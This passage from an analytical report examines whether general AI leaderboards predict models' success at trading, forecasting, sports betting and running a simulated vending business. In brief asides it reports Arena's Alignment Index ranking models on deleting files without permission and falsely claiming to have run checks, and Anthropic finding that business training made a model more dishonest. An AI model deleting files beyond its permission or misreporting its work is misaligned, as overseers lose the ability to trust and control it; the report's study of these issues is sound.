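Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't establish how people would vote. The objection is sound, and *Style Outweighs Substance* adds a reason for caution: it found that such judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of a model's quality. Still, the experiment shows that training can raise a preference score a great deal without a matching improvement elsewhere. How much this happens on the real leaderboard is unknown.

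The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says open models made up 40.9% of its leaderboard, and that its critics counted only 8.8% because they left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. It also says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. When the critics presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they kept their main conclusion that selective disclosure biases arena scores.

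### How Arena ranks models now

Arena changed some of its practices after the dispute but kept private testing. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena lets all developers test several versions of an unreleased model and shares conversations from those tests with them. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Arena shows new and leading models more often and reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores. If Arena collected votes on a model before its release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

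Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted the resulting votes since May. These votes come from conversations already under way, with longer and harder prompts. Arena noticed two new biases in them, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that had been answering. It corrects for both as it does for style.

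In November 2025, less than two weeks after Yu and colleagues' trading test ended, Arena added an expert leaderboard based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts and eight leaderboards by occupation. The business, management and financial operations leaderboard would be a more natural guide to trading than the overall ranking, though people still vote before anyone knows how a decision turned out.

The biggest departure from pairwise votes is Agent Arena, launched in June 2026. Here people give an agent a whole job, such as building a website or analysing a set of files, and the software picks the model at random. Because the choice is random, a difference in average results between models is an effect of the model and not of the kind of people who prefer it. Arena began with five signals:

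- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint
- whether the agent puts a mistake right after a correction
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

Arena compares each model's results with those of a randomly chosen model and averages the differences. Its standings of 13 August 2026 covered 49 models and almost 1.8 million sessions. Claude Opus 5 ranked first with an improvement of 12.2%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 12.0% (Arena, 2026).

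Arena is still changing how it defines its agent signals. The original measure of recovery covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena replaced it in October with the number of failures per command, and many models' ranks changed. That month it also launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models by failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have run checks. Arena updated the agent signals again on 18 November and introduced an Agent Arena Index.

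Agent Arena resembles a decision task more than the text leaderboard does, because the model has to take many steps and use tools. It still doesn't score economic results. A user can see right away whether a website works, but has to approve or reject an investment plan before knowing its returns.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

A score can measure general ability only if such an ability exists. The main evidence that it does is the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* studies this agreement with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called the first principal component, accounted for about half of the variance in the data behind the Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. All the benchmarks had positive weights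 of similar size.

Half of the variance is a lot for one component to explain, but the figure depends on which benchmarks are included. If every pair of 17 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, Epoch AI's median, the first component would account for (1 + 16 × 0.73)/17, or 75% of the variance. Few models had scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

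According to Epoch AI, the index's correlations with individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are bound to be fairly high because the index includes those benchmarks.

A second component, which was only borderline significant, gave high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because Claude models had the five highest scores on it and OpenAI models had the five lowest.

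Results from LiveTradeBench give no reason to prefer this second component as a predictor of trading performance, even though trading is a task for agents. The benchmark tested three of the five most Claude-like models, all of them Claude models, and two of the five least Claude-like, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. In shares, the Claude models earned an average of 3.3% and the OpenAI models 4.4%. On Polymarket, the Claude models lost an average of 7% and the OpenAI models 27%. This is a sample of only five models, and the group that did better in shares did worse on Polymarket.

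Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or the abilities may be separate and developers work on them together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if there is a single ability, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at judging companies. If the abilities are separate, it will get better at trading only if its developer trains it for something similar.

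Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers couldn't have trained on correlate with the general factor. A live trading test meets that condition because training data can't contain future prices, but its results are far noisier than those of an ordinary benchmark.

### If arena scores capture only part of the factor

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index leaves out ratings like arena scores because its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it can't show how closely they follow the general factor. But we can still work out how a partial connection would affect a trading study.

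Suppose general reasoning has a correlation of 0.7 with arena scores and 0.5 with trading skill. Reasoning then accounts for 49% of the variance in arena scores, and the rest comes from style and other things voters like. If those other things have nothing to do with trading, the correlation between arena scores and trading skill is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$$

A perfect measure of reasoning would have a correlation of 0.5, so using arena scores would hide almost a third of the relationship.

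A noisy test would hide almost all of this difference. If returns have a reliability of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the observed correlations would average 0.11 for arena scores and 0.16 for a perfect measure of reasoning. A study would need roughly 2,000 models to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that gap. A study of 21 models can't show whether arena scores predict trading performance less well than a perfect measure of reasoning would.

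The calculation changes if the other qualities voters like are related to trading. For instance, if models tuned to please voters also followed popular opinion when betting, the correlation could fall below 0.35 or even turn negative. That might seem to explain why models with higher arena scores tended to do worse on Polymarket.

### A combined index as the predictor

Epoch AI lists index values for 18 of the 21 models in LiveTradeBench, all except DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two versions of Qwen3-235B. As a direct check, the new calculation below replaces the arena scores with these values. If a model is listed with several settings, the calculation uses the ordinary one, without extended thinking for the Claude models and with medium effort for GPT-5 and o3.

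| Model | Index | Index rank | Return in shares | Return rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1 | +5.31% | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 2 | +1.95% | 18 | 256 |
| Grok-4 | 145.9 | 3 | +4.30% | 7 | 16 |
| o3 | 144.1 | 4 | +6.04% | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 139.4 | 5 | +2.10% | 16.5 | 132.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 | 6 | +3.73% | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 138.4 | 7 | +3.93% | 8 | 1 |
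| Grok-3 | 138.07 | 8 | +3.22% | 12 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 138.04 | 9 | +2.10% | 16.5 | 56.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 136.30 | 10 | +2.45% | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.25 | 11 | +6.25% | 1 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.22 | 12 | +3.63% | 10 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 13 | +3.07% | 13 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.6 | 14 | +4.46% | 6 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 129.7 | 15 | +5.15% | 4 | 121 |
| GPT-4o | 129.1 | 16 | +3.55% | 11 | 25 |
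| Llama 4 Scout | 128.9 | 17 | +4.65% | 5 | 144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 127.5 | 18 | +2.72% | 14 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 993.5, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 993.5}{18 \times (18^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{5961}{5814} = -0.03$$

The index predicted performance no better than the arena scores, which had a correlation of 0.054 across all 21 models. Using each model's highest listed index value, including those with extended thinking, also gives a correlation of −0.03. The three missing models all finished in the lower half in shares, so adding them would raise the correlation only if their index values were low.

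As with the arena scores, the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.45. It also depends heavily on two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second and fifth on the index but finished at or near the bottom in shares. Without them, the correlation is 0.22, though their influence is no reason to exclude them.

The models vary widely in ability, so a narrow range doesn't explain the result. Their index values run from 127.5 to 150.0, a wider gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics competition, Llama 3.3 70B solved 5% and GPT-5 solved 87%. Epoch AI lists scores on this test for all 18 models except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the other 17, the test scores and the index each have a correlation of 0.12 with returns in shares, so a pure test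 of reasoning predicted those returns no better than the combined index.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on such an index need not represent equal gains in ability, because the spacing depends on modelling assumptions. This doesn't affect these calculations, which use only the order of the models.

On Polymarket, the correlation between Epoch AI's index and returns is −0.21, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.29. The correlation for arena scores is −0.38, but for a slightly different set of models. Both intervals include zero, so the negative relationship may well be due to chance. If it is real, voters' tastes can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's index contains no human votes.

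Leaderboards based on exams rather than votes are therefore still a poor guide to these returns. Yu and colleagues were wrong to treat an arena score as a plain measure of reasoning, but a better measure would have given them much the same figure for shares. A combined index did predict profits in Galanis's artificial markets, where luck mattered much less. This suggests that noise in share returns, more than the choice of leaderboard, is the main obstacle to finding a relationship.

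## Forecasting and betting

The fourth premise is that trading is representative of economic decisions in general. The tasks closest to trading are forecasting, where a model estimates how likely an event is, and betting, where it stakes money on that estimate. If general rankings also failed to predict success at these tasks, that would give the premise some support.

Forecasts are much easier to score than investments. An event either happens or it doesn't, and a model can answer hundreds of questions at once. It can also score well without any information that market prices don't already reflect.

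### Accuracy and general ability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. If $p_i$ is the probability a model gives to event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over $N$ questions is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

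ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. The models answer before anyone knows the outcomes, so they can't have memorised the answers.

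*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports a correlation of −0.68 between models' arena scores and their Brier scores. Lower Brier scores are better, so models with higher arena scores tended to forecast more accurately. Accuracy also improved steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. These models are long out of date. The reported p-value of 0.003 implies a sample of about 17 models, fewer than the 21 that Yu and colleagues used when they found a correlation of 0.054 between arena scores and share returns.

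Newer models show a similar relationship. *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between ForecastBench accuracy and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index across 23 models. The Fisher formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.87. The same index had a correlation of −0.03 with share returns in LiveTradeBench. If the true correlations were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 60, or somewhat more often because models from the same developer are not independent.

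In the June paper, 31 models also forecast events in simulated worlds, and these events could not have been in their training data. At the forecast horizon that gave the clearest comparison, the correlation between accuracy and the index was 0.63. Memory of real events is therefore unlikely to explain why stronger models forecast better.

One reason for the contrast with trading is that rankings by forecasting accuracy are far more repeatable. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, split ForecastBench's market questions into random halves and found a reliability of 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. Part of that reliability comes from differences between prompts, because the rankings include the same models with and without the market price in the prompt. Even so, 0.87 is far above the 0.2 or less estimated earlier for a single trading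 run.

Scores on different forecasting tests also correlate fairly well. A November paper on the simulated worlds, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), compares three tests on the models they share. ForecastBench has a correlation of 0.77 with FutureEval and 0.60 with Prophet Arena, and the correlation between FutureEval and Prophet Arena is 0.86. Prophet Arena scores live forecasts against the market's and gives less weight to questions that the market has nearly settled.

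The fourth premise therefore fails for forecasting, because the index predicts fairly well which models forecast accurately, even though it did not predict share returns.

### Level with the best human forecasters

The ForecastBench paper extended its trend line to estimate that models would match superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, at an arena score of 1,406 (interval 1,346 to 1,633). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that models would match them in November 2026.

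AI models probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench some months earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the humans in preliminary results.

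The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, on questions that the newer models never answered, so it has to adjust for how hard each set was. In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment objects that this compares improving models with human forecasts from 2024. The company sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

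Cassi's system searches for news, splits questions into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models, so it would not appear on a leaderboard of individual models.

### Why accuracy need not pay

A bettor earns money only by disagreeing with the market price and being right, so a forecaster who repeats the price can have an excellent Brier score but no reason to bet.

Two forecasters can have the same expected accuracy but different expected profits from betting. Suppose there are 100 contracts, each costing 50 cents and paying a dollar if its event happens. The true chance is 50% for 90 of them and 80% for the other ten. The first forecaster always copies the price and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. The second knows the true chance for the ten mispriced contracts but says 40% or 60% at random for the rest. Her expected score is 0.16 on the ten and 0.26 on the 90, which also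 averages 0.25. If she bets a dollar on her preferred side of every contract, she can expect to gain 60 cents on each of the ten and nothing on the others, for a total profit of $6. The first forecaster has no reason to bet because his forecasts always match the price.

Subtracting the market's own score doesn't solve this. Vaticinus Research points out that when all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's average score shifts everyone's score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking.

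Copying the market price can raise a model's score considerably on ForecastBench, because many of the prompts include a recent price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyses the standings on 11 August using the Brier Index, a scale from 0 to 100 on which 100 is perfect and 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess (Epoch AI). ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

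Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market, while none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. He says the forecasters lost to the price they were given in the prompt. This is slightly unfair to them, because the score he tested uses the price from the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard also failed to beat the older price.

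### From a forecast to a stake

Even a bettor who knows something the market doesn't can lose money by betting too much. In 1956 the mathematician John Kelly worked out the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest over many bets. If $p$ is the chance of winning and $r$ the profit per pound staked, the bettor should stake this share of the bankroll:

$$f^* = \frac{rp - (1 - p)}{r}$$

At even odds, $r$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $2p - 1$. If the true chance of winning is 55%, the formula gives a stake of 10% of the bankroll, but a bettor who believes the chance is 70% will stake 40%.

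Both have a real edge, since the bet is better than the odds suggest, but only the first will usually get richer. With a 10% stake, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. The average change in its logarithm is

$$0.55 \ln 1.1 + 0.45 \ln 0.9 = 0.005$$

or growth of about 0.5% a bet. With a 40% stake, it is

$$0.55 \ln 1.4 + 0.45 \ln 0.6 = -0.045$$

After each wins 55 of 100 bets, the first bettor has turned £1,000 into £1,650 and the second has £11 left. The second bettor's strategy still makes a profit on average, because each bet gains an average of 4% of the bankroll, but that average profit depends on a few extremely lucky runs.

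There is a general formula behind these numbers. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true chance of outcome $x$, $q(x)$ the chance implied by fair odds, and $p(x)$ the bettor's estimate. The bettor divides the whole bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to $p$. (In the example, putting 55% on one side of an even bet and 45% on the other has the same effect as staking 10% on the first.) Fair odds pay $1/q(x)$ per pound, so if $x$ happens the bankroll is multiplied by $p(x)/q(x)$. Average growth is then

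$$g = \sum_x p^*(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = D(p^* \| q) - D(p^* \| p)$$

Here $D(a \| b) = \sum_x a(x) \ln \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$ measures how far the estimate $b$ is from the true chances $a$. Growth equals the market's distance from the true chances minus the forecaster's. In the example, the market's distance is 0.005 and the overconfident bettor's is 0.050, so growth is −0.045, as calculated above. A bettor who estimated 60% would be about as wrong as the market, but in the other direction, and would roughly break even.

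Professional gamblers guard against this by staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount. With a quarter of that amount, the bettor who believes the chance of winning is 70% would stake 10% of their bankroll, which is the correct stake in this example.

Costs make it even harder to profit. A bookmaker's odds imply probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. With a margin of 5.3%, a winning £1 bet on an even chance makes a profit of about 90p instead of £1. For someone with a true 55% chance of winning, the best stake drops from 10% to 5% of the bettor's money, and growth falls by almost four fifths, from 0.5% to 0.11% a bet.

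The growth formula also shows what the models' forecasts might be worth. Using 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, Vaticinus Research estimated how much combining a model's forecast with the market price improves on the price alone. The average gain was about 0.001, in the same logarithmic units as growth. At fair odds and with no fees, a bettor who used that information perfectly would grow their bankroll by roughly 0.1% per bet. For the superforecasters in the one round with published human forecasts, the gain was about 0.09, or roughly 9% per bet.

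The models' gain did not increase between 2024 and 2026 or with capability. Outside share trading, this is the best evidence of a disconnect between general capability and economic performance, because it comes from many models and forecasts and is not affected by luck in bet sizes. Stronger models got better at forecasting but not at telling when the price was wrong. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, and its figure for humans comes from 23 people in a single round. It also found somewhat larger gains among systems that do their own research, but considers that result fragile.

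### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can forecast and manage their stakes over a whole season. Agents replayed the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time, with a bankroll scaled to £100,000. Each agent had match results since 1993, player statistics and bookmakers' odds with a margin of about 5.3%. It wrote its own forecasting programs and bet on wins, draws and numbers of goals. Agents had to place at least one bet on each of the 120 matchdays, but it could be as small as a penny.

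Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported that General Reasoning, the company behind the test, had tried eight models. The current paper ranks five, with five seeds each. It excludes Grok 4.20, Arcee Trinity and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which were in an earlier version with only three seeds each. Grok and Trinity struggled to operate the software, and two of Trinity's runs never placed a bet. Those two runs would have ranked near the top if their results were taken at face value, because they kept their full bankrolls.

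These are the results for the five, with values from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index added:

| Model | Index | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Forecast error above market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | 146.5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
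| Kimi K2.5 | 148.4 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. An agent that bet a penny each matchday would have kept nearly all its money and finished ahead of every average in the table.

Premier League odds are hard to beat, which could explain why no model made money on average. But a bettor who picked sides at random would lose only about 5% of each stake to the bookmaker's margin, so market efficiency can't explain losses of 50% to 90%. The last column suggests that poor forecasting is a better explanation. It compares the models' forecasts with the market's on the bets they placed, using log loss, which is similar to the Brier score but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Apart from the tie at the top, the larger a model's error, the more it lost.

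Under the growth formula, a full Kelly bettor at fair odds loses money at a rate equal to the gap in log loss. A gap of 0.016 would cost about 1.6% of the bankroll per bet, or more than 80% over GPT-5.4's average of 115 bets. GPT-5.4 lost far less because it staked much smaller amounts. In one run it concluded that it had no edge over the market and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season. Recognising the lack of an edge is a useful economic skill, and in this test it was more valuable than any forecasting program the models wrote.

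The higher-rated models tended to lose less. The rank correlation between the index and average return, newly calculated from the table, is 0.70. With five models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, and the confidence interval runs from −0.59 to 0.98. The two highest-rated models came first and second, and the differences between them and the bottom two were statistically significant. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored within about a point of the leaders on the index, went bankrupt in at least one run and finished behind the much lower-rated GLM-5. All the runs covered the same season, so a few surprising match results could have affected every one of them.

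Remembered match results could have helped the stronger models, because the season ended before all five models' training cutoffs. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, but it still followed its statistical model, as the rules required. Grady and colleagues found no sign that agents exploited such knowledge, and the agents' results make large-scale cheating unlikely.

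Much of the loss came from agents failing to carry out their plans. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating a quarter of the Kelly stake but never managed to call it. It ended that run by accidentally betting about £114,000, 98% of what it had left, on Burnley against Luton. In eight of the 25 runs, the agent declared the season over before it ended. In 22 runs, the agent had no general way of handling newly promoted teams, although the data provided included no top-division matches for Luton.

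Grady and colleagues scored the strategies separately from the results, using a 52-point marking scheme that experts from betting funds helped write. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 22.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the worst results relative to its index rating, also had the lowest strategy score, 8.8%. In three further runs, Opus could read the marking scheme. Its average strategy score rose to 55% and its average loss shrank to 0.7%, so it could evidently carry out better strategies than it had chosen without the scheme.

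A person with two years' experience of football forecasting spent a week on the same task and made 5.1% from only 39 bets. The strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, according to that person's own probabilities. A deep learning researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%, and a well-known statistical method from the 1990s lost 15.4%. This method beat only three of the five AI models in Grady and colleagues' figures, although they write at one point that it outperformed all of them.

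More information doesn't necessarily make football forecasts much better. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kick-off, without placing bets. Letting them search the web improved their Brier score by only 0.023.

### Real money on prediction markets

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on events. The models traded from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and from 9 February they also traded on Polymarket. They made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes and could put at most 15% of an account into one market.

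All six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi. On Polymarket, they lost an average of 1.1%. The third and fifth columns below are new calculations from the account values Zhang and colleagues report.

| Model | Kalshi, to 14 February | Kalshi, after 14 February | Kalshi, whole period | Change in rank | Settled Kalshi positions won | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 1st to 5th | 51.9% | −1.85% |
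| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | joint 2nd to 3rd | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | joint 2nd to 6th | 41.0% | −2.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 4th to 4th | 48.0% | −0.42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 5th to 2nd | 28.8% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 6th to 1st | 15.4% | no trades |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy was the main reason some models lost less than others. The Kalshi results give this some support, though from only six models. The share of settled positions that a model won has a rank correlation of 0.66 with its return over the whole period. Weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, so any skill the test measured was largely in predicting temperatures and snowfall.

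The share of positions won is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it ignores the price. A contract bought for 20 cents makes money on average if it wins 30% of the time, while one bought for 80 cents loses money on average if it wins 70% of the time. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and almost broke even. Across the five models that traded there, the correlation between the share of positions won and return was −0.5.

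Trading costs probably explain part of the losses. The buying price of a contract is often two to five cents above the selling price, so a model that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 before the event is decided loses 4%. The agents closed more than half of their positions early. On Kalshi, the models that made the fewest trades tended to lose the least, except for Grok 4.1 Fast, which made a few large bets and was usually wrong.

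The contrast between the two exchanges is smaller than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They compare the 1.1% loss on Polymarket with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi and state that both cover the same four weeks. But the six Kalshi accounts were already down by an average of 13.8% on 14 February and finished down by 24.0%, so they lost about 12% of their remaining money after that date. The models also traded much less on Polymarket, where they chose their own markets, and the Polymarket average includes one model that made no trades.

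The table gives little reason to expect the Kalshi ranking to repeat. The rank correlation between returns before and after 14 February is about −0.8. The two models that had lost the most by then lost the least afterwards, perhaps because they had become more cautious or had less left to risk. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences in returns to systematic differences between the models rather than luck, but the order nearly reversed in the second period, which is hard to reconcile with a stable difference in skill.

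Epoch AI lists index values for four of the six models. GLM-4.7 has the lowest, at 143.8, and lost the least over the whole period. Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.4, is nearly tied with GPT-5.2 for the highest, and lost the most of the four. The rank correlation is −0.4, compared with 0.70 in KellyBench, but samples of four and five models are too small to show whether the true correlations differ. LiveTradeBench's negative correlation on Polymarket, across 21 models, was not statistically significant. General rankings predict which models forecast well, but no betting test has yet included enough models or lasted long enough to show whether rankings also predict which models make or keep money.

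## Running a business, bargaining and spending a budget

Traders and bettors have to beat a price that well-informed people have already set. A shopkeeper deciding what to charge for a can of cola doesn't. Suppose a shop buys cola at $1 a can and sells 120 − 40p cans a week at a price of p dollars. Its weekly profit in dollars is

$$(p - 1)(120 - 40p)$$

Profit is highest at a price of $2, when the shop sells 40 cans and makes $40. At $2.50 it makes $30, and at $1.25 only $17.50. A manager who finds the right price earns the extra money every week, with little luck involved. If general ability helps with economic decisions, the effect should be easier to see in running a shop than in trading shares.

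If a rival opened next door and customers always bought the cheaper can, each shop would gain by undercutting the other until the price was close to $1 and neither made much. So the fourth premise, that trading stands for economic decisions in general, could be wrong for a shop on its own but closer to right for one with competitors.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, built Vending-Bench to test how well a model runs a small business over a long time. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes the second version, in which the agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, and decides what to stock and what to charge. Sales depend on the price, the day,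 the season and the weather.

One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model can see only about 69,000 tokens of the run at a time, so it has to keep notes to use older information, such as which supplier cheated it eight months earlier.

The second version also added suppliers who try to cheat, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A model's score is its average year-end bank balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

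The models at the top of the ranking have sometimes also led on general benchmarks. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and it also leads them by about two points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 5 set a vending test record of $11,182 in the summer of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). At about that time, it also ranked first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, with 61 points to Claude Fable 5's 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59, according to the website Tosea.

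Even the record is only 18% of the estimate for a good human strategy. Market efficiency can't explain a score that low.

### Stronger models that earned less

Between those two successes, Anthropic released two models that did worse than an older one. Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026 and outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). These are some of the results closest to office work, all at the maximum effort setting, with the vending machine in the last row:

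| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Research in company filings (Finance Agent v2) | 51.5% | 53.9% |
| Calculations from US Treasury documents (OfficeQA Pro) | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Jobs that combine several software tools (MCP Atlas) | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Complete business workflows (AutomationBench) | 9.9% | 15.5% |
| Vending-Bench 2, final balance | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes mistakes by Opus 4.8 that the company usually sees in much weaker models. The model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept overlapping notes under names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

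Anthropic partly explains this by a change in training. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with agents that try to exploit it, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had also made the model more dishonest. Opus 4.8 behaved better but was easier to cheat and worse at negotiating. Its general scores still rose while its business results fell, which gives rare evidence of what can cause the two to diverge. Epoch AI thinks abilities may be separate, in which case one that a developer stops working on could fall behind the rest. But the two models may differ in other ways too, so the missing training may not explain the whole drop.

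Opus 4.8 did worse when it reasoned for longer. It finished with $5,787 at high effort, almost twice as much as at maximum effort. Opus 4.7 did better at maximum effort, finishing with $10,937 compared with $7,971 at high effort. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the software had to condense its earlier work more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost more information as a result.

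The cost of reasoning may also have contributed, if the simulation bills for reasoning tokens. It charges the agent $100 for every million tokens the agent writes, so an extra 28 million would account for the entire $2,800 difference between Opus 4.8's two balances. That would be a large share of a run's output, which is typically 60 to 100 million tokens. In that case, a good manager would notice that reasoning had become one of the firm's main expenses.

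Claude Fable 5, released in June, followed the same pattern. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that it ranked first on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index with a score of 161, two points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model finished well below Opus 4.7 at every effort setting.

The four Claude models in these results rank in the order Opus 5, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 by general ability. Opus 5 also earned the most money, but Opus 4.7 came second, ahead of the other two. The rank correlation is 0.4 if Fable 5 earned more than Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and 0.2 if it earned less. With only four models, all from one company, neither correlation is much evidence about models in general.

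With only five runs per model, luck can also affect the scores. Andon Labs mentions a run in which Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". One mistake of that size lowers a five-run average by $1,800, while the record set by Opus 5 is only $245 above Opus 4.7's balance. That gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation between runs of the same model were below about $170, which seems very unlikely when one email can cost the business thousands. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is much less likely to be due to luck, because it would be significant with any standard deviation up to about $5,400.

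### Haggling with suppliers and rivals

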